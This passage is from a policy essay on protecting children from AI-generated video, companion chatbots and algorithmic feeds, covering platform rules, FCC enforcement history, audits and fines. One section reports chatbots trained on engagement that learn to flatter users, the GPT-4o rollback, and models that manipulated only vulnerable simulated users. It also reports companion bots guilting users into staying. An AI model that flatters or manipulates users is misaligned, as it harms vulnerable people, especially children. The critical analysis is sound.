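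The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’ and violence* pointed out that the researchers had no sample of children, no cognitive tests and no control group. They also did not report how many such videos exist or who watches them. They used "brain rot" in its everyday sense, for the supposed effects of watching too much fast and meaningless video. The essay, *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), is more cautious than the coverage and suggests only that the clips "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate". It does not test whether the videos affect cognition, so even the "could" in the Euronews headline overstates its evidence.

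The researchers found a weakness in TikTok's moderation. TikTok bans extremely violent material, but these clips were still on the site, perhaps because bright colors and cartoon faces make them look harmless. This would be fairly easy to test by submitting cartoon and realistic versions of the same scenes to moderation software.

There is not yet better evidence of harm from generated video. In *YouTube Filling With Horrifying AI Slop for Children*, Landymore reports that Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thought the toddler videos might be harmful but wanted more data. Developmental psychologists have plausible reasons for concern, since young children learn best from stories with a beginning, middle and end, and none of the clips the Times reviewed lasted much longer than 30 seconds. The clips also take time from better programs, and the preschool trial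 by Christakis and colleagues suggests that such swaps matter. Some errors can be identified without a long study, such as in an alphabet video Engelbrecht found, where a realistic-looking teacher eats a raw elderberry, which is poisonous.

### Six demands and YouTube's answer

In April 2026, 135 organizations and 102 experts signed a letter to the heads of Google and YouTube, which Fairplay had organized. They asked YouTube to:

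- label all AI-generated videos clearly
- keep them off YouTube Kids
- prohibit them among videos made for children on the main site
- stop recommending them to anyone under 18
- give parents a switch for them, with AI videos off by default
- stop investing in AI-generated videos for children

The last demand referred to Google's $1 million investment in Animaj, a studio that uses AI to make children's videos. YouTube replied that it already limited AI content on YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels", that parents could block channels, and that it was developing labels for the app. The Times had nevertheless found such videos easy to come across on YouTube Kids, and YouTube removed three that the newspaper sent it.

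The bans would also exclude good videos. Engelbrecht makes educational material with AI herself and checks it before release. Lowenstein wants to use AI to translate good programs into dozens of languages. A rule about how a video is made is easier to state than a rule about quality, but it gives honest makers a reason to hide their tools, much as the made-for-kids label gave creators a reason not to apply it. The demand about recommendations is easier to defend because it targets the feed, which supplies most of the views, and parents could still find the videos by searching.

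### A label that leaves out cartoons

YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI content in 2024. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* exempted anything "clearly unrealistic", such as animation or a person riding a unicorn. The exemption suits a rule meant to stop adults from mistaking a fake disaster for a real one. But much of the video made for toddlers is animated, so the rule doesn't cover it, even though toddlers are the viewers least able to tell that something is wrong.

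In May 2026, YouTube moved the label for photorealistic videos to a more visible place and began adding it automatically when its software detects AI. Any disclosure for animated videos stays in the expanded description, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). The new labels did not apply to YouTube Kids, according to Mashable's *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026). The current rule, in YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, requires disclosure of AI-generated music that is the main focus of a video. A cartoon with an AI-generated nursery rhyme therefore seems to need a disclosure for its song but not for its pictures.

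Extending the label to cartoons would not be enough. A two-year-old cannot read it, and Franz argued in Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube’s Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* (2026) that research shows such disclosures do not work for children. YouTube also states that a label alone does not affect recommendations or pay. A label would be much more useful if software acted on it, for example by hiding labeled videos when a parent has turned them off. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) reported that YouTube still offered no such setting in November 2026.

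### Cutting off the money

Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, made fighting AI slop a top priority for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). That month the company terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views.

YouTube's main tool is a payment rule. In July 2025 it renamed its policy on repetitious content "inauthentic content" and clarified that the policy covers mass-produced videos. A year later it listed three categories of videos that cannot earn money, which are generic or repetitive videos, unsatisfying or off-putting videos, and videos in which AI personas discuss sensitive topics (Tubefilter, 2026). Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said the policy itself had not changed (Net Influencer, *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*). YouTube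 can also restrict advertising on individual children's videos that violate its quality principles. In December 2026 it was reportedly planning to stop paying for AI-generated music (Kotzer, 2026, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*). Many toddler videos are songs, so this could affect them more than the labels do.

Payment limits suit slop because its makers produce it almost entirely for money. In the earlier example, a maker who earns nothing from the hit loses $200 and has no reason to order another 2,000 videos. But if YouTube acts only after a reporter calls, the maker has already collected the $1,000 and can open a new channel the same day. Engelbrecht proposes withholding advertising revenue from any channel that uploads faster than a human team could, until a person has reviewed the channel. Nobody would have to prove that a particular video is AI-generated.

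The rules also affect creators they should not. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators who never showed their faces* that creators who make their own videos but never appear on camera complain that YouTube's systems penalize them as if they made AI slop. YouTube was also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate on a five-point scale whether a video is AI slop, and creators doubted that viewers could tell. Their concerns are quite relevant to children's video, where it is normal to use puppets, drawings or animation instead of a human face. Creators who lose their income this way need a quick way to appeal to a human reviewer.

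### How a chatbot learns to flatter

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. The model first learns to predict text. It then learns which replies people prefer, as people or software score many replies and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. What the score measures therefore matters as much as the ranking objective does in a feed.

Suppose a 13-year-old writes that her friends left her out and she wants to stay home from school. One reply agrees that her friends are horrible. Another sympathizes and suggests that she call the friend she trusts most. Suppose users would approve of the first reply 80 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, and that she would send 12 more messages after the first but only 2 after the second, because she would be on the phone. A developer might use this score:

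score = probability of approval + 0.05 × further messages

The first reply scores 1.4 and the second 0.7. Training would favor the flattering reply on either measure alone, and combining the two widens the gap.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their anger. It withdrew the update within days. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

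Irvine and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, also provide direct evidence on session length. They tested a system on the companion app Chai that wrote several candidate replies and sent the one most likely to keep the user talking. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and over 30 percent more users came back. The researchers reported this as a success but did not ask whether the users were better off.

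A model's average results can hide its worst effects on a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. The study did not involve real children, but a developer that tests a model only on typical users, most of them adults, could miss this behavior.

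### Companions and toys

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and many remember earlier conversations. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried one. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies pressed them to stay, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments with adults, such replies made people stay longer, often out of curiosity or annoyance. Like autoplay, these replies prolong use, and a lonely 12-year-old may find them harder to ignore than a countdown to the next video.

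In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle in January 2026. By then Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18.

Toys bring chatbots to much younger children. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published tests of several AI toys. A teddy bear called Kumma, which used an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics at length. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. The bear was sold for small children, although OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot. OpenAI cut off the toy's maker. The same month, Fairplay advised parents not to buy AI toys, which seems sensible for preschoolers until someone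 shows a benefit.

### Rules for young users

A chatbot can answer a 9-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, which no broadcaster could do. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. With these users, the models should avoid romantic role-play, take extra care when discussing body image, refuse to help them hide dangerous behavior from parents, and encourage them to seek support from people offline. OpenAI tries to predict which users are under 18, so a user whose age it misjudges may get the wrong rules.

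Other developers have set different age limits. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. Google has offered a version of Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, months after Reuters reported on an internal document that had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted that passage after Reuters asked about it. Outsiders can object to a bad rule only if they can read it, which is a good argument for making companies publish the rules they give their models.

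Several laws already apply:

- California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind her every three hours to take a break and that she is talking to a machine, and take steps against sexual content. Users whom a violation injures can sue.
- New York has required a similar suicide procedure and regular reminders, for users of all ages, since November 2025.
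- The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age to distort behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm.
- COPPA limits the data that chatbots and toys may collect from children under 13.

California's reminder is the weakest of these provisions. Three hours is a very long conversation for a child, and dismissible reminders did little on Instagram. SB 243 also depends on what the company knows, so it has the same flaw as COPPA's actual-knowledge test. The European ban covers design, but regulators must show significant harm, which is difficult when the only record is a private conversation.

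None of these laws specifies what a developer may train a model to maximize. A rule against training on minors' session length or return visits would address the cause more directly, but a regulator would need access to the company's training records to enforce it.

### Testing the generator

Researchers test chatbots with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the replies. *MinorBench* (2025) tested six models with 299 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, drugs and sex, phrased as a child might ask about them. It found that results varied widely between models and with the instructions the models received about their young users. *SproutBench* (2025) tested 47 models with 1,283 prompts covering three age groups from infancy to 18. It found that more interactive models tended to be less appropriate for the child's age, which is a concern for companies that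 sell AI companions.

In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, repeatedly sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to ChatGPT's underlying model, and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 replies harmful. That test came before OpenAI's rules for teenagers, and developers have since replaced most of the models in all three tests. The scores are out of date, but researchers can run the prompts again on any new model.

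Most benchmarks score a single reply, so they miss dangers that build up over weeks, such as a chatbot becoming a girl's only confidant. Refusals can also do harm. A child who describes abuse at home needs a reply that takes her seriously and tells her whom to call, but a test that counts refusals may rate a model as safe for declining to discuss it. A better test would simulate long conversations, include children in distress, and check what the model does when the child tries to end the conversation.

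### Can a chatbot teach?

A safe chatbot might still waste children's time, so its benefits need testing too. Two randomized trials reported in 2026 had different results. In one, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. That is more than a typical year's progress there, and would move a child in the middle of a ranking of 100 up about ten places. The strongest students gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

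In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Khan Academy's exercises produced small gains, which were about the same with or without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that students seldom used the tutor. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may explain the difference, but the schools, the tutors and the alternatives also differed. At an American university, access to a course tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, though the students there were adults.

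These trials measured what students learned. A developer that measured only how much students used the tutor would not have known whether it taught them anything, and could have increased usage by making the tutor give away the answers.

### Which safeguards survive when every output is different

| Safeguard | Generated video in a feed | Private conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Works for a library or a sample of a channel | People cannot review each reply, but software can |
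| Provenance labels | Useful if parents' settings act on them | Tell a child little, because every reply is generated |
| Limits on pay | Remove the main reason to mass-produce | No uploader to penalize |
| Restricted catalog | Strong, if reviewers have seen every item | Works only if the system chooses from approved material |
| Tests of the generator | Weak, because makers can switch tools | The main safeguard |

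A library of reviewed videos protects the youngest children best, and payment limits can reduce the harmful video that reaches everyone else. Testing the generator helps less, because a creator whose tool blocks a gory image can switch to another tool. Provenance labels have the same weakness when they rely on marks that only some tools add.

The safeguards that remain for a conversation are tests before release and automatic filters on each reply. Both leave a predictable number of failures. If a model passes 3,000 realistic test conversations without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that it fails in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Filters then catch some of the remaining failures. At the rates in the earlier video example (one unsuitable reply in 1,000 and a filter that catches 95 percent), a child who gets 50 replies a day would see an unsuitable one about every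 400 days, which many parents might accept. A million such children would see 2,500 a day in total, and the failures would probably cluster in the long, distressed conversations where they do the most damage.

A generative system can still work partly like a restricted catalog if it assembles its answers from reviewed pieces. With 20 openings, 20 middles and 20 endings, a storytelling toy could tell 8,000 different stories about a dragon at school, and its maker would have to check only 60 passages and a sample of the combinations. The child could not take the story anywhere she liked. A four-year-old may not mind, but a 15-year-old who wants help with an essay cannot use a system like that, so protecting older children will depend much more on the tests.

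Developers also have to repeat those tests whenever they change a model or its instructions, because a safety result applies only to the version and instructions tested. A television episode that a reviewer approved in March is the same episode in June, whereas a developer can change a chatbot overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

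## Checking compliance and catching evasion

The FCC relied mostly on stations to report their own compliance. Every quarter, stations filed a report listing their educational programs, with airtimes and target ages. They also kept advertising records in a public file. When a station applied to renew its license, it had to certify that it had stayed within the advertising limits or list every violation. The FCC based its sanctions on how many times a station had exceeded the limits, by how much and over what period.

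GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added up the results of the renewal rounds that began in 1996 and 2004. More than 600 stations had reported 6,910 violations. Of these, 5,332 were for airing too much advertising, 847 were for breaking other advertising rules, such as the ban on host-selling, and most of the rest were for incomplete public files. Fines came to almost $3 million, or about $430 per violation and $5,000 per station. Stations generally received only a written admonishment for less serious violations.

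Stations reported their own violations because hiding one could bring a larger fine or cost them their license. But a station can only report what it notices, and staff at one independent station told GAO they did not monitor their children's programs and would not know about a violation. The quarterly reports also had errors. Some stations listed educational programs outside the permitted hours, or more airings than could fit in a quarter.

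These reports were also the FCC's main source on how the educational rule was working. According to HispanicAd's *FCC Study* (2000), the agency used them to review 130 stations and found an average of about four hours of educational programs a week. Stations had moved or canceled 5.4 percent of scheduled airings, which the big networks usually did for sports. The review did not cover how many children watched.

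### Seven violations on cable

Cable and satellite companies had to follow the same advertising limits as broadcasters and carried far more children's programming. But they had no broadcast license to renew, and FCC officials told GAO that none had ever reported a violation. The FCC itself found seven violations. Five involved inadequate records at cable operators, and the other two were advertising violations that staff discovered in 2003 by watching samples of programs. Staff checked again in 2004 and found none.

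Each of those two violations covered many separate breaches, and the FCC would have recorded 622 advertising violations if it had counted them individually. One network broke the rules on advertising content 31 times in about a year. The other exceeded the time limit 591 times, with more than 1,000 extra 30-second commercials. Together the networks paid $1.5 million, about half as much as all the stations paid over two renewal rounds.

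The totals of 6,910 and seven are very weak evidence of whether broadcasters or cable companies behaved better, because a count of violations depends on who checks, how often, and what they count as one violation.

The FCC also misjudged its own spot checks of broadcasters. Each year from 2000 to 2004, it watched two to four hours of children's programs on each of about 25 stations. It found one violation in five years and stopped, partly because it had found so few. A rough calculation suggests it should have expected about one. If 1,200 stations each aired four hours of children's programs a week for ten years, they aired about 2.5 million hours. The 6,179 advertising violations that stations reported would then be about one for every 400 hours, and the FCC had watched between 250 and 500 hours. Its sample was too small to show whether stations were obeying the rules or hiding violations.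 In 2011 the agency told GAO that it had restarted its audits of cable and satellite companies.

Self-reporting is also slow. In December 2006 a network sent its affiliated stations an advertisement that broke the rules, and most of them did not have to report it until the renewal round that began in 2012. The FCC had no system for checking whether they all reported it. In renewal applications filed between 2020 and 2023, Univision disclosed that 41 stations had shown too much advertising during *Pokémon*. It paid $300,000, according to Winslow's *Univision Pays $300,000 to Settle FCC Investigation into Kidvid Violations*.

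### Soap operas as educational programs

In 2004, Univision's stations started listing telenovelas, or Spanish-language soap operas, as educational programs for children. One of them, *Cómplices al Rescate*, was about 11-year-old twin girls. In August 2005, the United Church of Christ asked the FCC not to renew the license of Univision's Cleveland station. An expert hired by the church called the program's educational content "incidental" at best, according to Education Week's *Federal File* (2007), and the church's lawyer said the show was aimed at adults. A Hispanic media group later objected to two other telenovelas on Univision's San Francisco station.

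FCC staff then read the quarterly reports of all of Univision's stations. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2007) lists 24 stations that had relied on telenovelas for 116 weeks, which potentially left each 309 hours short of the guideline. The stations had named these programs in their reports all along, but it took outside complaints to make the FCC examine the evidence. The stations kept listing telenovelas for more than a year after the first complaint.

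In March 2007, Univision agreed to pay $24 million, which one FCC commissioner called the largest fine in the agency's history. Investors were buying the company for $13.7 billion at the time, and Next TV's *FCC Approves Univision Sale* explains that licenses generally cannot change hands while complaints are pending. The fine was less than 0.2 percent of the sale price, so a long delay could have cost the company more. Because Univision settled, the FCC never had to rule on whether the company had committed serious violations.

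### Four kinds of evasion

Most of the ways that broadcasters and advertisers got around children's rules fall into four groups, and each has an equivalent online.

| Evasion | Television example | Sign to look for online |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeling | Telenovelas listed as educational | Many children watch videos that lack the made-for-kids label |
| Shifting to uncovered time or channels | Food commercials moved to programs outside the British restrictions | Children's use falls on a restricted feature and rises on an exempt one |
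| Meeting the letter with weak content | Sports shows with a token lesson | Approved videos fill the required places, but reviewers rate them poorly |
| Moving the sale into the program | Cartoons about toys | Children see few formal advertisements but many promotions by creators |

A sign like this justifies an investigation but does not prove evasion. The uploader may not know that children like his videos, for example. But some uploaders do hide what they post. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 186,727 videos on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, classified 6.11 percent as potentially harmful to teenagers, and found that uploaders used disguised wording and added noise to get past detection.

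### Scrolling as a 13-year-old

Outsiders can check a feed with a test-account audit, in which researchers open accounts with a chosen age and record what the service shows them. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) compared accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The researchers scrolled through 3,000 videos, spending about 20 seconds on each, and judged by hand which were harmful. The younger accounts saw more harmful videos in four of five comparisons. Their rates ranged from 7.8 to 15 percent, compared with 4.7 to 8.3 percent for the older accounts. Most of the harmful videos were only mildly harmful, and some were parodies of extreme views.

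*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) found little difference by age in how much harmful content accounts were shown. The researchers ran ten accounts with a stated age of 13 and ten with a stated age just over 18 in Italy for four days and collected more than 7,000 videos. Software classified 2.3 percent of the feed as harmful in the median younger account and 3.4 percent in the median older one. When the researchers searched for risky terms, the figure was about 28 percent for both ages. TikTok sometimes blocked the English word "alcohol" for the younger accounts but still returned results for the Italian word.

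The audits used different definitions of harm, which may explain why they disagree. Xue and colleagues also used software that read only the videos' descriptions. When people checked a sample, only 59 percent of the videos it had flagged were harmful.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, provides clearer evidence of evasion. The audit paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21 that had the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). The accounts used TikTok in Germany for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. They watched, liked and saved any video that matched their interest and skipped the rest.

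TikTok showed the three adult accounts 515 advertisements that it was paid to show, and the three minors' accounts 28. It appeared to be obeying the European ban on using profiles to target advertising at minors. But it also showed the minors' accounts 237 promotions by creators and brands, only 14 of which had a label. The ban does not cover these promotions, because nobody pays TikTok to show them.

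Of the 237 promotions, 217 matched the account's interest. To measure the effect of profiling, the researchers took the share of each minor's promotions that matched the account's interest and subtracted the share on the same topic that the other minors saw. For the beauty account, 92 percent of promotions were about beauty, compared with 6 percent for the other minors, a difference of 86 percentage points. The differences for the three minors ranged from 84 to 93 points, compared with 10 to 16 points for the formal advertisements shown to adults.

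TikTok was probably not singling out minors, because the promotions shown to adults also closely matched their interests. Its recommender seems to treat an unlabeled promotion like any other video. For a 16-year-old who likes makeup, though, the result is much the same as targeted advertising. The researchers' software classified about nine in ten of the checked videos correctly, so TikTok could presumably find most of these promotions itself.

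### "Real people don't scroll like that"

Platforms object that test accounts do not behave like real users. TikTok made this argument in 2022 after the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that the app had recommended content about suicide to new teenage accounts within minutes. TikTok also said the test was too small and too short.

The criticism has some merit. Real teenagers don't watch every video for 20 seconds, and few have only one interest. Eltaher and colleagues also chose YouTube's least restrictive parental settings, which many families would not choose. But test accounts may also understate the danger, since a new account that never likes or follows anything may see less about dieting than a girl who has lingered on such videos for months.

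Realistic test accounts are essential for estimating what the average 13-year-old sees. Realism matters much less if a rule bans a service from ever recommending pornography to a child and a test account receives some after ten minutes of ordinary scrolling. A company might also learn to recognize test accounts and show them a safer feed, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Auditors should therefore vary how their accounts behave and keep the details secret until the test is over.

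### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor expects about 5 percent of a feed to be harmful and wants an estimate within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. If every video is an independent draw, the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Here p is the expected share, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 comes from the 95 percent confidence level.

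An auditor should collect the 1,825 videos from several accounts, because the recommender selects each video partly from the account's history, and one diet video makes another more likely. In the audit by Xue and colleagues, the median share of videos classified as harmful was 2.3 percent, but it was about 14 percent on one younger account and 25 percent on another. An auditor using only one account could have reported a rate close to the median or one several times higher.

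Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of videos per account and ρ measures how much more alike two videos from the same account are than two from different accounts. If the other eight younger accounts in that audit were all at the median, ρ would be about 0.1. At that value, the auditor needs:

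| Videos per account | Design effect | Accounts | Total videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 265 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 199 | 19,900 |
| 350 | 35.9 | 188 | 65,800 |

A single account that watched 1,825 videos would provide about as much information as ten independent videos. Having each account watch more videos soon stops helping, and even with unlimited videos per account, the auditor would need more than 180 accounts. The ten younger accounts in the Italian audit watched about 3,500 videos in total. At this value of ρ, that would give a margin of error of more than four points around an estimate of 5 percent.

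The dataset behind *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) has a better design, with 396 profiles and an average of 20 items from each. At the same ρ, that is enough to estimate an overall share of 5 percent to within one percentage point. But the profiles are split across 12 combinations of conditions, with an average of 33 in each, so the margin of error for a single combination would be nearly three points.

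Videos from the same channel also tend to resemble each other. In Wei and colleagues' study of child influencers, differences between channels accounted for 74 percent of the variation in views (on a logarithmic scale). A larger sample does not correct the errors of software that mislabels videos, so people need to check a random part of the sample. The auditor should report the spread across accounts as well as the average.

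### Real histories and company logs

Researchers can avoid artificial behavior by asking people to donate their data. Europeans have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and can pass it on. Radesky's laboratory relies on similar donations from parents. Donated data can also make test accounts more realistic. Xue and colleagues had each account watch 88 videos a day, close to the typical number found in an earlier study of donated TikTok histories.

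Families who volunteer their children's viewing histories may supervise their children more than other families do. A viewing history can also reveal a teenager's health worries or sexuality, so researchers need the child's agreement as well as the parents'. The history may leave out videos that the platform offered but the child ignored, and auditors would need those to check whether a minimum share of the videos offered had been reviewed.

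The company's own logs cover every account. The European Commission can order a large platform to provide data and explain its algorithms, and Ofcom can require a company to demonstrate how its systems work. A regulator could choose a random sample of minors' accounts, have the company remove the names, and measure what those children saw. The regulator should choose the sample because the company could leave out the worst accounts.

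Regulators should also ask for the results of every experiment that included minors. TikTok knew from its own test that its 60-minute prompt hardly reduced teenagers' use, but the public learned this through litigation. If TikTok had been required to hand over such results, a regulator could have judged the prompt soon after it launched.

### Auditors whom the platforms pay

European law requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. For *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) read the public versions of the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firms EY and KPMG had mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and checking a setting at one moment. These methods work fairly well for a ledger but less well for a recommender, which keeps changing as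 it learns from new data.

To check whether a platform complies with the ban on targeted advertising to minors, an auditor has to know how well the platform identifies minors. YouTube's auditors wrote that it did so "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no figure. Meta's auditors accepted the ages that users had stated. TikTok's auditors gave no opinion on its wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was already investigating the company.

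TikTok's auditors also admitted that they could not confirm whether its recommendation controls had worked throughout the year, and gave it a negative conclusion. Auditors of other platforms faced similar difficulties but did not mention them and gave positive conclusions. The confidential versions of the audit reports may contain more evidence. Still, a platform that chooses and pays its auditor has little reason to hire one that is frank about what it could not check. A regulator could address this problem by assigning the auditors itself and charging the platforms a fee. It could also require auditors to run test accounts.

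### How large a fine should be

A fixed fine is a heavier burden on a small company than on a large one. A fine of $50 million is a year's revenue for a company with $50 million in annual revenue, but about two hours' revenue for one with $200 billion. A fine of 6 percent of revenue would cost the smaller company $3 million and the larger one $12 billion. Australia's maximum fine for breaking its age rule is fixed, while the European and British maximums rise with revenue.

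Revenue is a useful basis for the maximum fine but a poor measure of how serious a violation was. If revenue alone set the fine, a company that also sells phones would pay more for the same harm to children than a company that only runs social media. The actual fine should depend on how many children the violation affected, how long it lasted, and how much the company gained from it.

Fines also have to account for the chance of getting caught. If a forbidden practice earns $100 million and regulators discover it one time in four, the fine has to exceed $400 million before the practice stops being profitable on average. Companies will report their own violations only if they expect to pay more for hiding them. If regulators find a quarter of hidden violations, the fine for a hidden violation has to be more than four times the fine for a reported one. Broadcasters had an incentive to report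 because they could lose their licenses for hiding violations. Platforms have no license to lose, so that incentive has to come from fines.

The law also has to define what counts as one violation. A ranking change that shows prohibited advertising to two million children could count as one violation or two million, much as the cable networks' 622 offenses counted as two. Counting a separate violation for each child on each day would make the penalty grow with the harm, and the maximum based on revenue would keep it from becoming absurdly large.

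### A report on what children see

The stations' quarterly form recorded only availability. A form for feeds should also record exposure.

| Subject | Availability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial videos | Number of reviewed videos in the catalog | Their share of prominent places and of children's viewing time |
| Harmful videos | Number found and removed | Number shown per 1,000 videos, for the median child and the most exposed 1 percent |
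| Advertising | Rules and labels in force | Number and minutes per child per day, including creators' promotions |
| Night use | Limits offered | Minutes per child between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on school nights |
| Parental controls | Tools offered | Share of children's accounts with each tool on, and the measured effect on use |

The company should report each figure by age group, with its sample size and estimated error, and explain how it determined users' ages. If it changes a definition, such as what counts as a high-quality video, it should publish results under both the old and new definitions for at least one quarter, so that readers don't mistake the change in definition for an improvement. A senior executive should sign the form, and the company should keep the underlying records long enough for an auditor to recalculate the figures.

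Regulators would also need to read the forms as they arrive, which the FCC failed to do with Univision's. They could compare each form with what a few hundred test accounts are shown. If a company reports that 1 percent of the videos shown to 13-year-olds are harmful, but the figure for the test accounts is 5 percent, the accounts may be unrealistic or the company may define harm more narrowly. Regulators can find out which by applying the definition they used for the test accounts to a random sample of the company's logs.
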